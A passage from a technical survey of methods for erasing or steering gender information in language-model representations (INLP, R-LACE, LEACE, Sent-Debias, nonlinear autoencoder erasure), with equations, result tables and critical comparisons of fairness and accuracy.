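1. Run both sentences through the embedding layer, take the first principal component of the differences, and call it P₀.
2. Project P₀ out of every token's vector in both sentences.
3. Feed the edited vectors to layer 1, compute the differences again, and call their first component P₁.
4. Project out P₁, feed the result to layer 2, and continue up to P₁₂.

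Each direction after P₀ describes the gender information that remains, or that a layer adds, after the earlier directions are removed. As expected, the later directions became much less similar to the one at layer 0. To debias any new sentence, one runs it through BERT and projects out the same stored directions, P₀ to P₁₂, each at its own layer.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method on five small networks, each trained on BERT's vectors without changing BERT. Four each predicted the intensity of one emotion in a tweet (joy, fear, sadness or anger), and the fifth predicted how positive its sentiment was. The test used 8,400 template sentences, such as "my mother feels angry" and "my father feels angry". Grouping these by template and emotion word gave 1,540 comparisons between a female and a male version, and an unbiased network should score the two versions alike. The table gives the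 results with vectors from the last layer. The last column gives the correlation between the network's predictions and the correct intensities for real tweets.

| Network | Women scored higher / men scored higher, before | After removal | Correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 92 / 291 | 197 / 177 | 0.666, 0.660 |
| Fear | 177 / 204 | 175 / 199 | 0.581, 0.593 |
| Sadness | 339 / 44 | 243 / 128 | 0.615, 0.604 |
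| Anger | 18 / 366 | 161 / 212 | 0.627, 0.626 |
| Sentiment | 399 / 1,130 | 872 / 622 | 0.659, 0.670 |

Removal made the predictions much more balanced with almost no loss of accuracy, although the sentiment network's remaining bias was in the opposite direction. The gaps were already small before removal. For joy, the average gap fell from about 0.040 to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Across the last two layers, the average gap grew after removal in 6 of 32 comparisons. All six were gaps in favour of the gender that the network had scored higher less often before removal. For example, the anger network had scored women higher in only 18 cases, by 0.007 on average, and after removal it did so in 161 cases, by 0.012. This looks more like a one-sided bias turning into noise than a failure of the method.

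These results call for caution, partly because the direction of the bias depended on the layer. With last-layer vectors, the joy network mostly scored men higher, but with layer 11 vectors it scored women higher in 310 cases and men higher in 74. BERT therefore doesn't seem to encode a fixed stereotype about joy. It encodes gender, and each small network uses that information in its own way. The test sentences also reveal the person's gender through a name or a word like "mother". The experiment therefore shows that projection can hide factual gender from a later network, but it provides little evidence about stereotypes attached to words like "nurse".

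### Earlier or later, hard or soft

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*. They built 74 versions of BERT that differed in where and how they projected out gender. The mildest edit changed only the final sentence vector, which BERT computes from a marker token at the start of the text. The second added an edit to that marker's hidden state after layer 12, the third added edits to every token's hidden state after layer 11, and the fourth added projections inside the attention heads of layer 11.

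A hard projection removes the whole component along g. A soft one removes only a share of it:

h′ = h − v(h·g)g

where v is the fraction of the variance among the gender pairs that this direction explains. If g explains 60%, the edit leaves 40% of the component in place. The team also tried removing two directions instead of one at layers 11 and 12.

They measured bias in two ways, both behavioural. One used BERT's built-in estimate of how plausibly one sentence follows another. They scored how much more plausible BERT rated stereotyped continuations than counter-stereotyped ones, and how much its rating of an unrelated continuation depended on gender. For example, BERT gave "Tomorrow is supposed to be cooler than today" a probability of 0.02 after a sentence about gentlemen at a men's retreat, but 0.999 after the same sentence about ladies.

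The other measure used 10,824 inference pairs of the kind Dev and colleagues devised. Its fairness score is the share of correct neutral answers multiplied by the share of occupations that get the same answer for men and women. The table shows the best result for each measure at each level, so the figures in a row can come from different versions. The last column gives the accuracy on ordinary inference questions for the version with the best fairness score, excluding versions that lost too much accuracy.

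| Deepest edit | Stereotyping (lower is better) | Gender gap on unrelated sentences (lower is better) | Inference fairness (higher is better) | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.705 | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Final sentence vector | 0.308 | 0.597 | 0.123 | 84.6% |
| Marker token, layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.532 | 0.137 | 86.8% |
| All tokens, layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
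| Attention in layer 11 | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.526 | 85.0% |

(For the last row, the paper's own summary gives a fairness of 0.412, but its full results show that this score belongs to a different version.)

Editing all tokens at layer 11 raised the share of correct neutral answers from 38% to 80% and the share of occupations treated equally from 10% to 81%. Editing only the final sentence vector has less effect because the layers have already combined the words.

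The fairness score can mislead without the accuracy figures, because a model that answered "neutral" to everything would get a perfect 1. One version scored 0.917, but its accuracy on ordinary questions had fallen to 70%. Soft projection preserved more of this accuracy than hard projection did, by 5.8 points on average when applied to the final sentence vector. Removing two directions completely tended to reduce stereotyping less than removing one, but weighting each direction by the variance it explained improved the two-direction results.

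Models with less stereotyping in next-sentence judgements were not consistently fairer in inference. Across all the models, the rank correlation between stereotyping and fairness was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. One of the versions with the least stereotyping, at 0.19, had a fairness of only 0.38 and an ordinary accuracy of 66%. Dawkins and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the settings separately for each task.

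Neither they nor Bhardwaj and colleagues report a comparison with random directions, which Dev and colleagues had shown to matter. General damage alone is unlikely to explain a rise in fairness from 0.04 to 0.65 when ordinary accuracy was still 84%, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the rise comes from removing gender.

### Debiasing whole sentences

The idea of editing the final sentence vector goes back to Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. Their method, Sent-Debias, extends hard debiasing from words to sentences. It collects real sentences that contain words like "he" or "mother" from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken opinion videos, and makes a copy of each with the gender swapped. It then encodes both versions, computes the principal components of the differences, and projects the top ones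 out of every new sentence vector. (One formula in the paper subtracts each gender's own average before computing the components. That would cancel the average difference between the genders, so the authors presumably meant the average of each pair.)

They measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that puts the test words into simple sentences such as "This is a nurse". On BERT, the average effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.256 after debiasing. When they estimated the subspace from simple templates instead of real sentences, the average fell only to 0.298. Averaging the vectors of individually debiased words raised the average to 0.861.

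The reduction was less reliable after fine-tuning. In a BERT fine-tuned on question answering, debiasing changed the score on one test of science against the arts from −0.087 to +0.716. Accuracy on sentiment classification dropped from 92.7% to 89.1%, with smaller losses on two other tasks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method edits every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", because nobody can list all the sentences that ought to be neutral.

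In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested the method more broadly, applying it to the last hidden states of four models, including BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that generates text from left to right. They also tested iterative nullspace projection, which trains a gender classifier, projects out its direction and repeats. Besides SEAT, they used two collections of stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Scores on both are the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped wording, so 50% means no overall preference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The GLUE score is an average over several language tasks after fine-tuning.

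| Gender results | BERT | BERT, Sent-Debias | BERT, iterative | GPT-2 | GPT-2, Sent-Debias | GPT-2, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, average effect | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 |
| StereoSet | 60.3% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 60.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.3% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 53.4% |
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 30.2 | 65.5 | 42.5 |
| GLUE | 77.7 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

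For BERT, both methods reduced all three bias scores, and Sent-Debias did so without hurting the model's predictions. For GPT-2, Sent-Debias achieved the largest improvement on StereoSet but more than doubled both the SEAT effect and perplexity. The higher perplexity makes the StereoSet result hard to interpret. As Meade and colleagues point out, a model that chose at random would get the ideal score of 50%, so a debiased model can look fairer simply because it has become worse at language.

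They don't explain the damage to GPT-2. Its hidden states may normally lie far from zero along the gender direction, so that zeroing that component disrupts the model, as it later did with Gemma-3. The GLUE scores barely changed, but that is weak evidence that the edit was harmless, because fine-tuning lets a model relearn what the projection removed.

The choice of sentence vector also affects the measured bias. The same version of BERT had an average SEAT effect of 0.354 in Liang and colleagues' experiment and 0.620 in Meade and colleagues'. Liang's group used BERT's built-in sentence vector, while Meade's averaged the hidden states of all tokens. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap.

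A later comparison was more favourable to these methods. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) tested them on seven models, including two versions of the much larger Llama 3.2 3B, and ranked each method by its results on StereoSet and SEAT. On a scale where higher is better, iterative projection averaged 0.67 for gender and Sent-Debias 0.60, against 0.17 for the unedited models. Language modelling also worsened only slightly on average, by about half a point for Sent-Debias on StereoSet's own quality score, so the collapse of GPT-2 seems to be an exception. LEACE, a newer method of linear erasure, ranked lower, at 0.36, and no method removed all the bias.

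Drechsel and Herbold found no method that significantly improved SEAT scores for race or religion. This is consistent with an earlier trial by Meade and colleagues, in which iterative projection raised BERT's racial stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.3% to 68.0% and Sent-Debias left it almost unchanged. These failures may be due as much to the word lists as to projection itself. Meade and colleagues defined race with six sets of words, three of which consisted of place names such as "Africa", "America" and "China", so directions estimated from them could easily capture geography instead of race.

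## Erasing gender from biographies

Sent-Debias and similar methods use lists of chosen words to define gender or race, and a badly chosen list produces a poor direction. Labelled examples avoid this problem. The usual source is a collection of online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and occupation, and the task is to predict the occupation without using gender. Researchers measure bias in the representations by testing how well a probe predicts gender from the biographies' vectors, and bias in behaviour by comparing the occupation classifier's errors on women and men.

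### The Bias in Bios task

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, searched a public archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and 397,340 biographies, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median length is 72 tokens. Because the first sentence states the occupation, the classifier is given only the rest, such as where a nurse studied and which patients she has cared for. The team took gender labels from pronouns and acknowledges that the resulting binary is a simplification.

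Their bias score uses the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. For occupation y, the gap is

Gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

If a classifier recognises 80% of female nurses and 65% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 0.15. In three kinds of classifier, the gap correlated with the share of women in each occupation (0.82 to 0.86), so the classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer.

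Such errors can make an imbalance worse. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 75% of the men. It finds 12 women and 60 men, so a recruiter who relies on it sees a group that is about 17% female instead of 20%.

Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" lowered the correlations only to 0.71–0.74, because other words also differ between women's and men's biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to an orchestra that auditions players behind a curtain, where the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender.

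Later researchers combine the 28 gaps into one number by taking the square root of the average squared gap:

G = √((Gap(1)² + … + Gap(28)²) / 28)

Squaring keeps gaps in favour of women from cancelling gaps in favour of men. "The gap" below means G.

### Train a probe, remove it, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Meade and colleagues later tried on BERT and GPT-2. It works as follows:

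1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the vectors, and take its weights w.
2. Project w out of every vector, which makes this probe useless.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors, project out its weights too, and continue until no probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Each new set of weights is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions.

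The team represented each biography by BERT's last hidden state for the [CLS] token at the start of the text. They ran 300 rounds of INLP and retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. When they instead represented each biography by the sum of its static word vectors, INLP lowered the correlation between the gaps and the share of women from 0.90 to 0.43, with all the names and pronouns still in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues had lowered it to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns.

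Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their experiments with word embeddings that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. That number turned out to depend more on their method than on the embeddings themselves.

### Why one direction is enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure holds exactly when all the groups have the same mean.

A linear probe gives each hidden state h the score w·h + b, so the two groups' average scores are w·m₁ + b and w·m₂ + b, where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' mean hidden states. If the means are equal, the average scores are equal for any weights w. The usual losses for training probes are convex, so the average loss within a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore never increases the loss, and no linear probe can do better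 than a constant score that doesn't depend on h.

To see the converse, take a logistic probe that starts from the best constant guess, with w = 0, and let p be the share of examples in the first group. The slope of the loss with respect to w is then

p(1 − p)(m₂ − m₁)

If the means differ, this is not zero, and moving w slightly towards m₁ − m₂ lowers the loss, so the probe does better than a constant guess.

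"Better than chance" here means a lower loss, not higher accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still be informative when both groups have the same mean. For example, one group might score −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, while the other scores +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average zero, but a cut-off at zero sorts 90% of cases correctly, although a probe trained in the usual way would not find it.

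To erase a two-valued attribute, an edit only has to map the difference between the two class means, m₁ − m₂, to zero, and removing one direction does that. The edit can project out the difference of means or use midpoint editing along the same direction, which is related to the method Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection along the difference of means protected word embeddings against linear probes about as well as INLP's many rounds, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. An attribute with k values needs at most k − 1 directions; Belrose and colleagues, for example, removed 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT with 17 directions.

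INLP needs more rounds because it projects out the probe's weights, which generally point in a different direction from the difference of means. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the best probe's weights were proportional to (1, −0.8). If the group means are (0, 0) and (1, 0) and both coordinates have variance 1 within each group, projecting out these weights leaves 62% of the distance between the means. If the groups are also equally large and normally distributed, the best probe's accuracy falls from 80% to 59%. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), would have lowered it to 50% in one round. A second round of INLP removes the only remaining dimension in this example, but in BERT's 768 dimensions, a new probe can still detect gender after many rounds.

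Removing unnecessary directions can also mislead researchers about which layers matter. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, their own method damaged word prediction most at layer 11. INLP, which removed 360 directions, damaged it most at layer 6.

### Two ways to remove only one direction

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues set up the search as a game between two players. One player chooses a probe's weights w to predict gender. The other chooses a projection P that removes k directions to make the prediction as bad as possible:

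min over w, max over P: loss(y₁, w·Ph₁) + … + loss(yₙ, w·Phₙ)

Here hᵢ is the vector for biography i and yᵢ is its gender label. INLP solves only the first player's problem and then removes the resulting direction from the vectors.

The game is hard to solve directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the second player cannot move smoothly from one to another. R-LACE allows such averages during training. It alternates small improvements for the two players, moves the matrix back into the permitted set after each step, and in practice ends close to a true projection. If the probe is a linear regression instead of a classifier, the exact solution is to remove the direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the label. For two groups, this is the direction of the difference of means.

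Removing one R-LACE direction from GloVe vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 50% on the kind of stereotyped words that Gonen and Goldberg had clustered. Removing 20 directions with INLP did not bring accuracy down to chance, and removing up to ten principal components of the differences between pairs like "she" and "he" had no significant effect. Removing a single direction was therefore enough to hide the stereotypes from a linear classifier, but that direction had to come from the stereotyped words themselves.

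LEACE needs no training, because Belrose and colleagues found a formula for the smallest edit that makes the means equal:

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − m), with W = Σ^(−1/2)

Here m is the mean of all hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. W rescales the space so that the variance is the same in every direction, P keeps only the component along W(m₁ − m₂), and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, writing δ for m₁ − m₂, the formula simplifies to

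h′ = h − δ · [v·(h − m)] / (v·δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE therefore measures each hidden state with v, the weights of the best least-squares probe, but subtracts along δ, the difference of means. Yao and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of object, and LEACE uses each for its proper purpose.

In the two-coordinate example, with positions measured from the overall mean, LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂). It replaces the first coordinate with the value predicted from the second, whereas projecting out δ would set the first coordinate to zero. If the groups are equally large, the average squared change is 0.61 with LEACE and 1.25 with the projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear map plus a constant shift equalises the group means with a smaller average change. On BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

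The smaller edit helps most when the layers or classifier after it are not retrained. He et al. note that if two projections remove the same direction, an unregularised linear classifier retrained to its optimum makes the same predictions after either one.

### How much fairer the occupation classifiers became

The table shows the results with BERT's vectors. The first row comes from the original INLP experiment, the next four from the R-LACE paper and the last two from the LEACE paper. The gap before erasure ranged from 0.145 to 0.198 across the papers, so their final values are not directly comparable.

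| Method | Directions removed | Gender probe accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 300 | – | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.3% → 99.0% | 79.1% → 79.1% | 0.145 → 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 99.3% → 53.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 99.3% → 52.5% | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 99.3% → 52.8% | 79.1% → 77.3% | 0.145 → 0.102 |
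| LEACE, same classifier | 1 | to chance | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, refitted classifier | 1 | to chance | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

After R-LACE removed one direction, a linear probe could predict gender no better than always guessing the more common gender, which would be right 53.5% of the time. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell by 0.3 points. INLP needed to remove about 100 directions, and occupation accuracy fell by 7 points.

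The behavioural results are much weaker. After R-LACE, a linear probe could predict gender only at chance, but three quarters of the gap remained, and removing 99 more directions barely reduced it. The two LEACE rows suggest that retraining is one reason, because it lets a classifier learn to use what LEACE left behind. The classifier that had apparently learned its weights before the edit lost 58% of its gap. A classifier refitted to the edited vectors was slightly more accurate, but its gap was only 20% smaller than the original. The R-LACE and INLP results all come from retrained classifiers, so LEACE's 0.084 doesn't show that it is the better method.

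Fine-tuning BERT on the occupation task weakened the effect further. In the fine-tuned model, R-LACE lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but it lowered the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried training BERT against a gender classifier, a common alternative to projection. That classifier's accuracy ended near chance, but new probes could predict gender from the finished model with over 99% accuracy.

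### Gender within one occupation

Linear erasure makes the average vector for all women equal to the average vector for all men. But the gap is measured between women and men in the same occupation, and making the overall averages equal can conflict with closing that gap.

Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a data set are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. After linear erasure, no linear score can have such a difference. If the score is still to separate the occupations by the same amount, it has to move women down by 0.3 and men up by 0.3:

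| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surgeons | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average for the gender | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages now match, but gender has become detectable among the nurses alone. Female nurses and male surgeons, the two largest groups, are harder to distinguish because they are only 0.4 apart instead of 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier would also miss more female nurses than male nurses.

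He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when a binary task and a binary attribute are correlated. After linear erasure, either the vectors hold no linear information about the task, or the attribute is still linearly readable within at least one of the task's classes.

"Null It Out", the paper that introduced INLP, accounted for part of this problem by training each gender probe on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation. This may be why the original experiment roughly halved the gap even with a retrained classifier, although it also removed more directions than the later experiments did.

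They also measured how much more accuracy is lost to erasure as the correlation between race and sentiment grows. They trained a sentiment classifier on tweets whose race labels, as later work notes, came from dialect. When each racial group wrote half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When Black users wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the gap between the races fell from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the classifier's accuracy before erasure came from using race as a clue to sentiment.

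He et al. propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each class of the task instead. It removes at most two directions when both task and attribute have two values. On chest X-rays, it restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. The method deliberately keeps any information about the attribute that can be inferred from the task label. For the biographies, this would mean accepting that one could guess from a vector for "nurse" that the person is a woman, which is reasonable if the aim is to treat male and female nurses alike, but not if the aim is to hide gender. He et al. tested the method only on images.

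### What later classifiers can still recover

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe can detect. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3% on GloVe's stereotyped words, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered their gender with 85.0% accuracy. After R-LACE, similar networks exceeded 90%. Both teams therefore advise using the edited vectors only with linear classifiers.

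This advice doesn't fit a transformer, because the layers after an edit are nonlinear. So Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit to the hidden states that result from the earlier ones, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues had done with principal components. They tested this on part of speech, not gender. Erasing part of speech raised the prediction loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model therefore relied heavily on linear information about part of speech. The test doesn't rule out that nonlinear information remained.

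Even a linear occupation classifier can leak gender if it has more than two classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a two-dimensional example. One group's vectors lie in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, and the other group's lie in the other two. If the vectors are evenly spread, both groups have a mean of zero and no linear probe can separate them. But a four-class classifier whose weights point towards the corners (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) always gives the highest score to the vector's own quadrant, so the predicted class reveals the group exactly.

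A two-class linear classifier divides the space along one flat boundary, so if no flat boundary reveals the group, the classifier's predictions can't reveal it either. (The proof requires erasure to hold for probes that output only two possible probabilities, one for each side of the boundary. This requirement rules out cases like the skewed scores above.) With more classes, the classifier divides the space into regions using several flat boundaries, which amounts to a nonlinear test, so its predictions can still reveal the group.

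The two-class guarantee does not cover the biography task, which has 28 classes, or a language model's output layer, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The theorem shows that a leaking classifier can exist, but experiments are needed to measure how much gender information a classifier trained only to predict occupations would leak.

### An eraser that is not linear

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, tried to remove gender in every form, not just the linear one. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small conditional autoencoder on its hidden states. An encoder e turns a hidden state h into a code z = e(h) of 512 numbers. A decoder d then tries to rebuild h from z and the gender label c. Training minimises the average of the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty:

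‖h − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures any form of statistical dependence. With suitable kernels, its true value is zero only if z and c are independent. In that case, no probe of any kind could read gender from the code. The first term makes the encoder keep the rest of the information. Because the decoder receives the gender label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

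Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code z is independent of gender, z keeps everything in the hidden state except gender. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of gender, which is not true of occupations. In a simulation, they increased the dependence between the attribute and one of three other variables. A nonlinear probe on the code stayed at chance throughout, but the code lost more of the correlated variable as the dependence grew. A better method can avoid unnecessary damage, but it can't keep the part of the occupation signal that is also a gender signal.

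They tested the codes with a probe that had five hidden layers, much stronger than the small networks in earlier work. Before erasure, a similar network predicted gender from BERT, DeepSeek and Llama representations with at least 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The table compares the method with Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, at similar levels of gender leakage. Most of the figures after erasure are approximate.

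| Model | Gender probe after erasure | Occupation accuracy, before → after | Occupation accuracy with Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% → 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | – → 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 57% | 84.8% → 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 83.4% → 81% | 66–74% |

Three other types of probe predicted gender from the BERT codes with 54% to 57% accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of network. However, the codes are not perfectly independent of the attribute, since a statistical test on the tweets still found dependence on race in 10 to 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. The published figures also come from the best of five training runs. Simai and colleagues measured the fairness of classifiers trained on the erased codes only for tweets, not biographies, so those fairness results can't be compared with the gaps that INLP, R-LACE and LEACE achieved.

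The autoencoder still lowered BERT's occupation accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 0.3 points for erasing one direction with R-LACE, a linear method. Much of the difference probably comes from removing nonlinear traces of gender that overlap with occupation.

### Changing the output without removing gender

The same decoder can convert a hidden state to the other gender by rebuilding it with the opposite label. Simai and colleagues compared this method with several forms of steering in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model a biography followed by a fixed phrase to continue, and edited the last token's hidden state just before the model turned it into scores for the next token.

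They then checked how often the edited state made words of the target gender more probable than words of the original gender. They also trained new probes on the edited states to predict the person's original gender and occupation.

| Edit | States that favour the target gender | Original gender, probe accuracy | Occupation, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Matching the other gender's mean | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
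| Activation addition | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Matching mean and covariance | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Activation addition, which adds a fixed steering vector to a model's activations, made the model favour the target gender in 92.6% of cases. However, it also made the original gender easier to detect.

Simai and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it probably occurs because the edit depends on the original gender. Suppose the hidden states for women's biographies average 4 along the gender direction and those for men's average 2. If steering moves the women's down by 3 and the men's up by 3, the averages become 1 and 5. The model's unchanged output layer now treats the women's biographies as men's and vice versa. But the groups are twice as far apart as before, and a newly trained probe only has to learn that their order has reversed.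 Adding the same vector to every state would have left the gap, and so the probe's accuracy, unchanged.

A change in pronouns is therefore good evidence that the direction influences the output, but not that the information has gone. An output layer with fixed weights can't adapt to the edit, but a classifier trained afterwards can learn to use the remaining information, as the refitted classifier did in the LEACE experiment. Steering can also be undone. In a separate test on toxic language, probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy in states edited by mean and covariance matching, and with 84.9% accuracy after the researchers reversed the edit.

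The autoencoder removed much of the original gender, although 63.3% is still above chance and occupation accuracy fell by 6.7 points. When Simai and colleagues used it to write whole passages, replacing the hidden state at every new token, small reconstruction errors accumulated and perplexity rose from 2.28 to 8.97. They had better results when they kept the original state and added only the difference between its two decoded versions, one for each gender. This kept perplexity at 2.46, left occupation accuracy almost unchanged and still made 89.5% of states favour the target gender. But because this method keeps the original state, it is not guaranteed to remove the original gender.

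## Stereotyped and factual gender in pronoun prediction

A developer can remove stereotyped gender from a model and keep factual gender only if the model uses different internal signals to predict "she" after "nurse" and after "sister".

### Evidence from 2020 to 2023

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) traced which parts of GPT-2 pass gender on to its predictions. After "the nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "the man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They then reran the nurse sentence, replacing one part of the computation, such as a few coordinates of the hidden state for "nurse", with its values from the sentence about the man. The more this raises the ratio, the more of the effect passes through that part. Across 169 occupations, the strongest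 effects were in the word vectors and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers.

They also studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each have their own weights for how much information to take from each token, using WinoBias, a collection of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For example, "the nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and transplanted the resulting attention weights into the original sentence. In the small version of GPT-2, transplanting 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as transplanting all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Gender information therefore seems to come from the words themselves,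 while the middle layers determine whom a pronoun refers to.

These experiments can't separate stereotyped from factual gender, because replacing "nurse" with "man" changes both. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) used orthogonal probes to try to separate the two by identifying the components of a model's embeddings that encode each. Filtering out the stereotype components made the embeddings of profession names less biased. *Dual Debiasing*, a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, also reports reducing stereotypes while preserving factual gender. The two signals therefore seem at least partly separable.

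Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, found much less separation in GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model similar to GPT-2. They computed directions from the model's weights instead of estimating them from examples. Suppose a later part of the model multiplies a hidden state x by a matrix W, and the vector n picks out the score of "she" minus the score of "he". Then

n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x

so Wᵀn is the direction in x that determines the choice of pronoun. (For the non-linear parts of the model, they used a linear approximation.) They computed one direction for choosing between "she" and "he" after a person's name, and another for choosing between occupations such as "nurse" and "programmer" in "my friend [name] is an excellent". Along two routes through the model, the cosines between these directions were 0.966 and 0.977. A cosine of 0.966 is an angle of 15 degrees, so projecting the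 occupation direction out of the pronoun direction would leave only 26% of its length.

Dunefsky and Cohan then steered the hidden states of male names along the occupation direction until the model suggested "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" about as readily as it did for women. The same edit moved the average pronoun score after male names from −5.1 to 4.9, close to the 5.0 for female names, so the model now predicted "she" for men. This test probably exaggerates the harm of debiasing, because it makes male names look female instead of neutral. But because the directions are so close, even moving the names only to the midpoint would affect both tasks. The model also predicted occupations from names in this experiment, which is not quite the same as predicting a pronoun from the word "nurse".

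### Shared circuits in Llama and Olmo

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze compared stereotyped and factual gender directly in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Each prompt in their benchmark, also called GKnow, pairs a gender cue from one of five categories with an answer from another. The categories are pronouns, explicit words such as "woman", first names, factually gendered nouns such as "sister", and stereotyped words such as "nurse" or "nurturing". "The sister is nice, isn't" should continue with "she", and a biased model also continues "the nurse is nice, isn't" with "she". The experiments used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts. The analysis concentrates on pronouns and words like "female" as answers, because the models gave very low probabilities to any particular name or noun.

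Veloso and Schütze first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward layers that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. They ran each prompt alongside a version with the opposite gender, estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in output, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then tested how well the circuit for one task performed on another, which they call cross-task faithfulness.

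In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender ("male" or "female") from stereotyped words fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from pronouns. Circuits found with nouns like "sister" also worked well for stereotyped words. Circuits for predicting words like "female" preserved more performance on average when the answer was of the same type (77.2%) than when it was a pronoun (72.9%).

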